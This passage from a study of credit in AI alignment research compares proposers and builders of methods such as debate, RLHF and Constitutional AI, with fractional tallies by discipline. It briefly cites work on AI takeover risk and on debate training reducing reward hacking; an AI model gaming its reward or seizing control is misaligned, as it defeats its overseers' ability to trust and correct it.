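| Software | Writing and testing code | Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse, with Shauna Kravec and Dawn Drain, for the core reinforcement learning software |
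| Investigation | Running experiments and collecting evidence | Bai and Kaplan |

The taxonomy includes builders who would go uncredited if only the idea counted, but it doesn't assign relative weights to roles such as conceptualization and software. Journals may let researchers mark a contribution as lead, equal or supporting, but that compares people only within one role. Anyone who wants a total across roles has to choose the weights.

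Some alignment work also has no obvious contributor role. Writing a constitution might count as methodology, or even as writing the original draft, though the people who devised that role meant the text of the paper. Labellers who compare answers could be credited with investigation, since they produce the evidence, but journals normally collect contribution statements only from a paper's authors.

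Each CRediT statement also covers only one publication. A statement for DeepMind's debate experiment would credit conceptualization to whoever planned that experiment. The people who proposed debate in 2018 would appear only in the references, unless they had also joined the new project. CRediT therefore works best when one team proposed and built a method, as Anthropic did, and helps least when different teams did so, which is why credit for debate is hard to divide.

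### The argument about theory and experiments

Alignment researchers have argued about a related division, between theory and experiment. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a post on how ordinary training methods could lead to AI systems taking control from people. A commenter complained that theory dominated AI safety so completely that people in the field denied experiments could tell them much before it was too late.

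Cotra replied that she expected experiments to make up the "vast majority" of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of a takeover, both in hours worked and in the credit each kind of work should eventually receive. She was sceptical of most theoretical research except the Alignment Research Center's, and noted that she was married to its founder, Christiano. She also thought there was much less good experimental work than there could be, partly because many experimenters concentrated on difficulties she considered less central.

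Oliver Habryka, who later argued with Christiano about ChatGPT, objected. He accepted that there would be a lot of experimental work in the long run, but thought the previous five years of it had mainly made AI systems more capable, with almost no progress on alignment outside research into how models work internally. He wrote that most work on the problem so far had been theoretical, and had established that the problem existed and why it was hard. He could not see how Cotra could fail to value those arguments, since they were presumably why she worked on alignment.

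Cotra agreed that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had made a big difference by drawing attention to the problem early. But she did not expect the early work alone to end up with a very large part of the total credit, just as the founders of a company tend to own about 10% of it once it has grown large.

The comparison with founders is helpful, but it leaves out the growth in the value of their stake. If a company grows from $10 million to $10 billion while its founder's stake falls from 100% to 10%, the stake grows a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion. Similarly, a small share of the credit for a successful field can be worth more than all the credit for a field that nobody else joined. Founders' shares shrink because they sell stock to investors and give some to employees, on terms both sides accept. Researchers make no such agreement, so the comparison may predict how people will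 divide the credit, but it doesn't show that the division is fair.

Habryka's reply has the opposite weakness. There might have been no alignment experiments if nobody had argued that advanced AI was dangerous, but being necessary doesn't make the early theory worth more than the experiments. Henry Harris's remark that there would have been no penicillin without Heatley has the same limitation. The list of necessary contributions also goes back indefinitely, since neither the theory nor the experiments would have been possible without computers.

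Habryka and Cotra also disagreed about particular experiments. Habryka said he had not got much out of Irving's or Leike's work, and tended to think that OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries had been bad for the world. Cotra answered that new insight was the wrong test, because an experiment can be valuable without giving its readers any. She compared such work to a company improving its management, which makes the company run better even if it teaches economists nothing about management theory. Such experiments are valuable for the software, practical knowledge and starting point they give to later work.

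Cotra used debate as an example, arguing that AI companies would catch problems that ordinary human feedback misses if they had a well-developed way for models to criticise one another's output. She was unsure how valuable the existing experiments were, but her description fits what the DeepMind team went on to contribute. Word limits and slower training are unlikely to change anyone's view of the alignment problem, but the next team to train debaters will probably need them.

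A tally of proposers and builders cannot simply adopt Cotra's division between theory and experiment, because the two divisions group people differently. She named Irving, Leike and Christiano as people who had done early experimental work, but between them they had also proposed debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification. Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly described the problem, which does not count as originating a method. So if most of the credit goes to experiments, as Cotra expected, a good part of it may still go to people who proposed methods.

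### Would someone else have done it?

Proposers can argue that they set directions nobody else would have tried, which is fairly convincing for debate. It is hard to see why anyone in 2018 would have planned to make AI systems argue before a weaker judge unless they were already worried about how people could supervise those systems. The later teams also took the idea from the 2018 paper or its successors.

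The case for crediting the proposer is less convincing when several groups have the same idea at about the same time. Groups in Paris, Oregon and Germany published closely related methods for preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 and 2012, which suggests that the idea was within easy reach. If any one of them had done something else, the field would probably have lost little time.

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, raises a similar doubt about later proposals in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at the leading AI companies. He calls debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, all under discussion around 2018, "maybe-probably-equivalent". If they are equivalent, losing one would have mattered less. But their proposers were not independent. Irving and Christiano were colleagues, and debate came out of an attempt to understand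 amplification, so without that group all three might never have been proposed.

Builders can reply that a proposal's value is unknown until somebody tries it. Guan and Hou carefully matched their rewards to the theory of prover-estimator debate, but the incentives were still wrong. Process supervision barely improved final answers in its first experiment but clearly improved them in a larger one. A reader of the original proposals could not have predicted either result, so the experimenters discovered something as well as carrying out instructions.

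But other people might have replaced the builders too. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters by reinforcement learning in 2026, which suggests that a stable version would have arrived fairly soon without DeepMind. Ngo sees very little difference between OpenAI's series of papers on RLHF and what a far-sighted researcher who wanted only to make AI more capable would have done. If he is right, somebody would have built RLHF for commercial reasons, and the safety researchers who built it deserve less credit for its existence.

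By the same logic they would also deserve less blame for speeding up AI, which Ngo is reluctant to accept. He points out that the people most likely to have launched something like ChatGPT in OpenAI's place also said they were motivated by alignment and expected others to go ahead anyway. The members of a group can't all be excused on the grounds that the others would have done the same thing. Likewise, a team that built a method may still deserve some credit even if any of four others would have built it.

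Asking whether someone else would have done the same work is a useful check on exaggerated claims, but a poor rule for dividing credit. It would favour the proposers of debate over any single proposer of preference learning, even though both groups described methods that others could build. It also rewards builders for having what competitors lack, often computing power in this field. A university group that could have made debate work if it had had a company's computers would get no credit for that ability.

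### Ideas that nobody published

All these rules depend on a record of who had the idea, and sometimes there isn't one. Ngo had this problem when trying to work out who moved alignment research towards a more pragmatic and experimental approach around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015. He names Dario Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), as one of the main people behind the change, but Amodei published little about his views at the time. Ngo's impression is that Carl Shulman, another researcher, had some similar ideas but didn't share them publicly until much later.

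Ngo tells the story mostly through Christiano, who wrote extensively in public. Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, meaning very capable systems built without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. Ngo thinks these were the main arguments that changed the community's mind. That may be correct, but a historian who had only Christiano's posts would reach the same conclusion even if Amodei had persuaded more people in conversation. Ngo acknowledges that others influenced events in ways that are harder to trace.

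Even less of Amodei's thinking about scale became public. According to Ngo, Amodei wrote a long document around 2018 arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, but never released it. Ngo thinks the closest public equivalents are essays by the computer scientist Rich Sutton and the pseudonymous writer Gwern. The hypothesis is about how AI progresses, so it would not count in a tally of alignment methods. But a method described in an unreleased document would raise the same difficulty, because a few colleagues could have built it while everyone else credited whoever published first.

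Process supervision came close to this, and Ought avoided it by acknowledging Christiano and Uesato in its post.

John Couch Adams also calculated Neptune's position, and he gave his results to two senior British astronomers in 1845, months before Le Verrier published anything. British scientists later demanded a share of the credit for him. Under the usual priority rule, he was too late because he had not published. Until 2013, an earlier private idea could win under US patent law if a dated document or a witness supported it, though an inventor who hid a finished invention could lose that advantage. Now the filing date normally decides between rivals.

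A reasonable rule for alignment would be to credit an unpublished idea if there is a dated record of it and evidence that the builders used it. Amodei's document might meet the first condition. Without evidence of use, the idea may have come first but contributed nothing to the method people use.

Counting papers can also deny builders credit. OpenAI announced ChatGPT in a blog post instead of a research paper. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that let a language model browse the web. He quotes a researcher from the team who described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". John Schulman worked on WebGPT with several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Of these four, only Wu is listed on all three papers usually used to represent OpenAI's work on RLHF, so a count based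 on those papers would miss much of the work that led to ChatGPT.

Ngo's account also relies on memory, and he is arguing against the people he describes. He writes that the proposals for supervising advanced AI were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering work that Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei did. That description fits RLHF, which needed none of those proposals, but it fits less well with OpenAI's 2021 book summaries, which used one component of iterated amplification, or with Irving's plan to begin with RLHF and move on to debate.

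Publishing also exposes researchers to blame. Ngo thanks Christiano for recording his thinking in enough detail for others to examine, then uses that record to argue that Christiano's strategy failed. Researchers who persuaded their colleagues in meetings or private documents are harder to credit or blame, so any count that relies on publications will probably give too much credit and too much blame to people who write in public.

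## How the disciplinary tally changes with the rule

Preference learning, debate, process supervision and Constitutional AI all have working versions, but iterated amplification and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) do not, at least in the form their proposers described. Preference learning has two starting dates in the table below because the technique dates from 2011–12 and the version alignment researchers built on from 2017.

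| Method | Proposal | First demonstration | Working method | Years from proposal to working method | People in both groups | What the builders added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 2011–12 or 2017 | 2011–12 or 2017 | 2020 | 8–9 or 3 | Christiano and Amodei, counting from 2017 | Penalty for drifting from the starting model, trained labellers |
| Debate | 2018 | 2018, on images of digits | 2026 | 8 | No authors | Separate solver and critic, word limits, slower training |
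| Process supervision | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 1 | Uesato, up to the first demonstration | 800,000 labels for single steps |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 0 | The whole team | Graded labels, limits on the AI judge's confidence |
| Iterated amplification | 2018 | 2018, on toy tasks | None as proposed | – | Christiano, who helped manage the book summaries | Fixed division of books, RLHF at every level |
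| CIRL | 2016 | 2016, on small problems | None | – | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell | A faster calculation |

Debate is the hardest method to assign a date to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters in 2024 and compared them with a baseline, so a lenient reader could count it as the working method and shorten the interval to six years. But it did not test whether debate improved the models' own answers. Kenton's earlier team acknowledged in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that its tests, which used models not trained to debate, gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method. Carro and colleagues lend the 2026 date some outside support by crediting the DeepMind experiment with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking.

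### Patterns and exceptions

Methods reached a working version sooner when their proposers helped build them. Anthropic's team proposed its method and made it work in one paper, and preference learning took three years from 2017, with Christiano leading much of the work. Debate took eight years, and an entirely new set of authors made it work. If preference learning dates from 2011–12, it resembles debate, because a different group made it work eight or nine years later.

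Amplification and CIRL are exceptions. Their proposers kept working on them or on closely related systems, and neither method has yet worked as proposed. The dates suggest another explanation for the pattern. All four working versions appeared between 2020 and 2026, although the oldest proposal is from 2011. Each needed a capable language model, and people who proposed a method in 2022 already had one. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of having the same people from that of having better models.

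Author lists also miss some of the continuity. In the acknowledgements of the 2018 debate paper, Irving and colleagues thank Rohin Shah for comments on early versions, and they also thank Harri Edwards. Both men are among the 2026 training paper's eleven authors. At least three of the others, Kenton, Noah Siegel and Jonah Brown-Cohen, had worked on the 2024 tests with untrained models, so the 2026 team overlapped more with debate's earlier testers than with its proposers.

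The builders' additions varied less than the time they took. In three of the four working methods, the builders had to limit how far training could exploit an imperfect judge. OpenAI penalized drift, DeepMind set word limits, and Anthropic limited the AI judge's confidence. Only the word limits had a clear forerunner, the short statements proposed in 2018. Proposers probably tend to miss this sort of problem because nobody can see how a model will exploit a judge until they train the model.

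Process supervision did not need such a limit, because OpenAI's 2023 experiment never trained the language model against the reward model.

### What the proposers and builders studied

The simplest rule assigns people to disciplines by the field of their doctorate. Christiano's is in computer science, from the University of California, Berkeley. He submitted his dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, in spring 2017, the year the preference-learning paper appeared. He has also written papers on certifying random numbers from a quantum device and on the foundations of game theory, so he might count as a theoretical computer scientist in a tally with finer categories.

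Irving, the first and corresponding author of the debate proposal, took his doctorate at Stanford in 2007 with a thesis on simulating solids and fluids. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Geoffrey Irving* classifies it as computer science, and Stanford's computer graphics group lists him on its *People* page. Irving therefore counts as a computer scientist, but his doctorate was not in machine learning.

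Amodei, who co-wrote the debate proposal, studied biophysics and physics at Princeton. His thesis was on the collective behaviour of neural circuits, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei*. Physics is the natural label for his degree, though neuroscience would describe the thesis at least as well.

Kenton, who helped build debate, has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Queen Mary University of London, where he worked on string theory and cosmology. The 2026 paper marks him, Lili Janzer, Rory Greig and Tian Huey Teh as its four equal contributors.

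Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the CIRL paper, received a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley for *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), five years after he and his colleagues proposed CIRL. Classifying him by doctorate therefore relies on a qualification he did not have when they proposed it. Akrour did his doctorate at France's national institute for computer science, and Askell's is in philosophy.

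The tally leaves everyone else's field unknown. "Unknown" means that a person's doctorate is unclassified, and does not imply that they have none.

### The count by lead contributors

Fractional counting gives each method one unit of credit for origination and one for implementation. The people who led each kind of work share its unit equally. The count covers only the four methods that have a working version, so that the origination and implementation columns include the same methods.

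| Method | Lead proposers | Origination credit | Lead builders | Implementation credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Christiano (2017) | Computer science 1 | Christiano (2020) | Computer science 1 |
| Debate | Irving | Computer science 1 | Kenton, Janzer, Greig, Teh | Physics 0.25, unknown 0.75 |
| Process supervision | Stuhlmüller, Byun | Unknown 1 | Lightman | Unknown 1 |
| Constitutional AI | Kaplan | Unknown 1 | Bai | Unknown 1 |
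| Total | | Computer science 2, unknown 2 | | Computer science 1, physics 0.25, unknown 2.75 |

Dividing each total by four gives the shares:

- Origination: computer science 50%, unknown 50%.
- Implementation: computer science 25%, physics 6.25%, unknown 68.75%.

Computer science seems to get a larger share of the credit when it goes to proposers, but the unknown doctorates could change that. If all of them were in computer science, its share would be 100% of origination and 93.75% of implementation. If none were, the figures would stay at 50% and 25%. The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the count which rule favours computer science.

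The tally also depends on who counts as a team's leader. Christiano gets the implementation credit for preference learning because he led the 2020 team, although Stiennon is the paper's first author. Crediting Stiennon instead would move that credit to "unknown" and leave computer science with no confirmed implementation credit. Florey's laboratory raised the same difficulty for penicillin.

With only four methods, one person's doctorate can change a discipline's share by 25 percentage points. The methods are also a poor sample of alignment research because they were chosen for the contrasts between them. The percentages can show how sensitive a tally is to its rules, but they don't estimate shares for the whole field.

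### Mixing origination and implementation

Most people would probably want to give some credit to both groups. A mixed rule does this with a weight w between 0 and 1:

discipline's share = w × origination share + (1 − w) × implementation share

The proposers get all the credit at w = 1, and the builders get it all at w = 0. With equal weights (w = 0.5), computer science would have 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5% of the credit. Physics would have about 3%, and the remaining 59% or so would be unknown.

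The weight matters most when it changes which field comes out ahead. Suppose an outside field has origination share a and implementation share b, while machine learning has c and e. The two fields tie when

wa + (1 − w)b = wc + (1 − w)e

Moving the terms around gives w(a − c) = (1 − w)(e − b), and therefore

w = (e − b) / ((e − b) + (a − c))

The ranking reverses at this value of w if the outside field leads on origination (a > c) and machine learning leads on implementation (e > b). The outside field is then ahead when w is above this value, and machine learning is ahead when w is below it.

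With the confirmed shares, computer science stays ahead of physics at every weight because it leads on both measures. Physics has a = 0 and b = 0.0625, while computer science has c = 0.5 and e = 0.25. Computer science is treated as the home field here because the doctorates do not distinguish machine learning from the rest of it.

The unknown doctorates could still produce one. Suppose that Kaplan and Bai both turned out to have doctorates in physics. Physics would then have 25% of origination and 31.25% of implementation, against 50% and 25% for computer science. Here the outside field leads among builders instead of proposers, but the same formula finds the tie:

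w = (0.25 − 0.3125) / ((0.25 − 0.3125) + (0.25 − 0.5)) = 0.2

Physics would rank first if proposers received less than a fifth of the credit, so two doctorates would be enough to make the ranking depend on the rule.

### Coding by the source of the idea

Counting by the source of ideas does not depend on anyone's doctorate, so nothing is listed as unknown, but somebody has to decide which borrowings were important enough to count. Here each method counts as one unit, divided equally among the fields that supplied a main part of it.

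| Method | Sources of the proposal | Sources of the builders' additions |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (2017) | Machine learning 1/3, statistics 1/3, psychology 1/3 | Machine learning 1 |
| Debate | Machine learning 1/2, complexity theory 1/2 | Machine learning 1 |
| Process supervision | Machine learning 1 | Machine learning 1 |
| Constitutional AI | Machine learning 1 | Machine learning 1 |

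Statistics and psychology count because Christiano and colleagues used a formula from those fields to turn comparisons into rewards. Giving each field a third of the credit is generous for one formula, but the reward model could not have learned from people's choices without it. Debate took its alternating moves from complexity theory and its training by self-play from machine learning.

Machine learning gets 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.83 of the 4 units of origination credit, or 71%. Complexity theory gets 12.5%, and statistics and psychology get about 8% each. Machine learning gets all of the implementation credit, because the builders took their penalties, limits and labels from other machine-learning systems or arrived at them by trial and error.

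For the four methods together there is again no reversal, since machine learning leads on both measures. Debate taken alone can produce one, depending on how much of the proposal came from complexity theory:

| Complexity theory's share of the proposal | Machine learning's share | Weight at which the two fields tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

In the middle row, for example, a = 0.75, c = 0.25, b = 0 and e = 1, so w = 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Someone who thinks complexity theory supplied three-quarters of the idea would rank it first only if proposers deserved more than two-thirds of the credit. The 75% is a judgment on which well-informed people could disagree, and the ranking depends on it as much as on the weight.

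### Moving the origin of preference learning

If preference learning began in 2011–12, Akrour has the strongest claim to originating it, because the 2017 team said it had followed Akrour's basic approach. The unit of credit moves from Christiano to Akrour, and from an American company to a French public institute, but it stays in computer science, so the disciplinary shares don't change.

The tally could change slightly if everyone who published a related method in those years shared the unit of credit. The 2017 paper cites Pilarski and colleagues, who had people train the controller of a prosthetic limb and published at a rehabilitation robotics conference in 2011. It also cites Sugiyama and colleagues, who used preferences to control a dialogue system and presented the work at a speech conference in 2012. A tally that counted rehabilitation engineering or speech research as a separate discipline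 might give it a small fraction of the unit.

The method's date affects the tally when credit is coded by source, but not when it is coded by doctorate. If the method is dated to 2011–12, the 2017 formula counts as an addition by later builders. Leaving aside the Paris team's small borrowing from vision research, statistics and psychology then lose their 17% of origination and gain 17% of implementation, so they look like a source of practical improvements rather than proposals.

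### Counting every author

The last change divides each unit equally among a paper's authors. For debate, the proposal's three authors get a third each, so computer science gets two-thirds (Irving and Christiano) and physics gets one-third (Amodei). The training paper has eleven authors, who get an eleventh each. One of those shares, Kenton's, goes to physics, and the disciplines of the other ten authors are unknown.

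Fractional counting gives Amodei a third of a credit, almost four times Kenton's eleventh, although Kenton helped lead the training experiment and Amodei is listed last of three on the proposal. When a method takes a large team to build, this rule always gives each builder a small share.

Counting all fourteen authors equally in one list still implies a weight. It sets w at 3/14, or about 0.21, because three of the fourteen are proposers. For preference learning, with six authors in 2017 and nine in 2020, the same method of counting sets w at 6/15, or 0.4. A headcount therefore favours builders whenever they have the larger team, and by an amount that differs between alignment methods.

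For the other methods, the known authors are few. Christiano and Amodei are both on the six-author paper of 2017 and the nine-author paper of 2020. Askell and Amodei are among the 51 authors of *Constitutional AI*, which serves as both proposal and implementation. The totals are:

| Field | Origination units | Share | Implementation units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1/6 + 2/3 = 0.83 | 20.8% | 1/9 = 0.11 | 2.8% |
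| Physics | 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/51 = 0.52 | 13.0% | 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/51 = 0.22 | 5.5% |
| Philosophy | 1/51 = 0.02 | 0.5% | 1/51 = 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Unknown | 2.63 | 65.7% | 3.65 | 91.2% |

Among the confirmed shares, computer science leads on origination and physics leads on implementation, and the two tie at w = 0.26. This result is weak evidence, since physics leads only because Amodei and Kenton have public biographies, and more than nine-tenths of the implementation credit is unknown.

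### Which change matters most

The table puts complexity theory and machine learning together under computer science, so that counts by doctorate and by source use the same categories.

| Count | Origination: computer science | Origination: other known fields | Origination: unknown | Implementation: computer science | Implementation: other known fields | Implementation: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
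| Doctorates of lead contributors | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 69% |
| Preference learning dated to 2011–12 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 69% |
| Every author counted equally | 21% | 13% | 66% | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| Source of the ideas | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Coding by source instead of by doctorate changes the known outside fields' shares more than any other rule does. It raises their share of origination from zero to 17%, or to 29% if complexity theory counts as an outside field, and reduces their share of implementation to zero. Counting every author raises their share of origination to 13%. It also lowers computer science's share of origination by 29 points, but more than half of that goes to people whose field is unknown.

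Filling in the unknown doctorates could affect the tally more than any of these rule changes, since half of the origination credit depends on them. Anyone doing a tally should probably look up more of them before refining the formula.

The choice of methods affects the tally moderately. Adding amplification and CIRL to the origination count, with Christiano and Hadfield-Menell as lead proposers, would raise computer science from 2/4 to 4/6, or 67%. But Irving and colleagues argued that debate and amplification are nearly equivalent, because they correspond to two definitions of PSPACE, one based on games of limited length and the other on repeatedly splitting a problem to a limited depth. Merging the two methods would give 3/5, or 60%. In a count by source, the longer list would also include economics, since Hadfield-Menell named his dissertation after the economists' principal–agent problem.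 If economics received half the credit for CIRL, it would have about 8% of origination.

Philosophy's share depends mainly on whether writing a constitution counts as implementation. If the two philosophers who led the writing of Anthropic's 2026 constitution received half of the implementation credit for Constitutional AI, philosophy would have 12.5% of the implementation total, twice the confirmed share of physics in the count by lead contributors.

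A doctorate may also be the wrong measure of what someone knew when they did the work. After finishing his physics degree, Kenton worked as a data scientist, visited a machine-learning institute in Montreal and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Zac Kenton*, from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher there in 2018–19, before he joined DeepMind's safety team. By 2026 he had many years of experience in the field, so a tally based on recent experience would count him under machine learning, and would probably do the same for most of the other builders. For an organisation deciding whom to hire, his career is some evidence that a physicist can become good at building alignment methods, but it gives little reason to expect the same from one who has just left physics.
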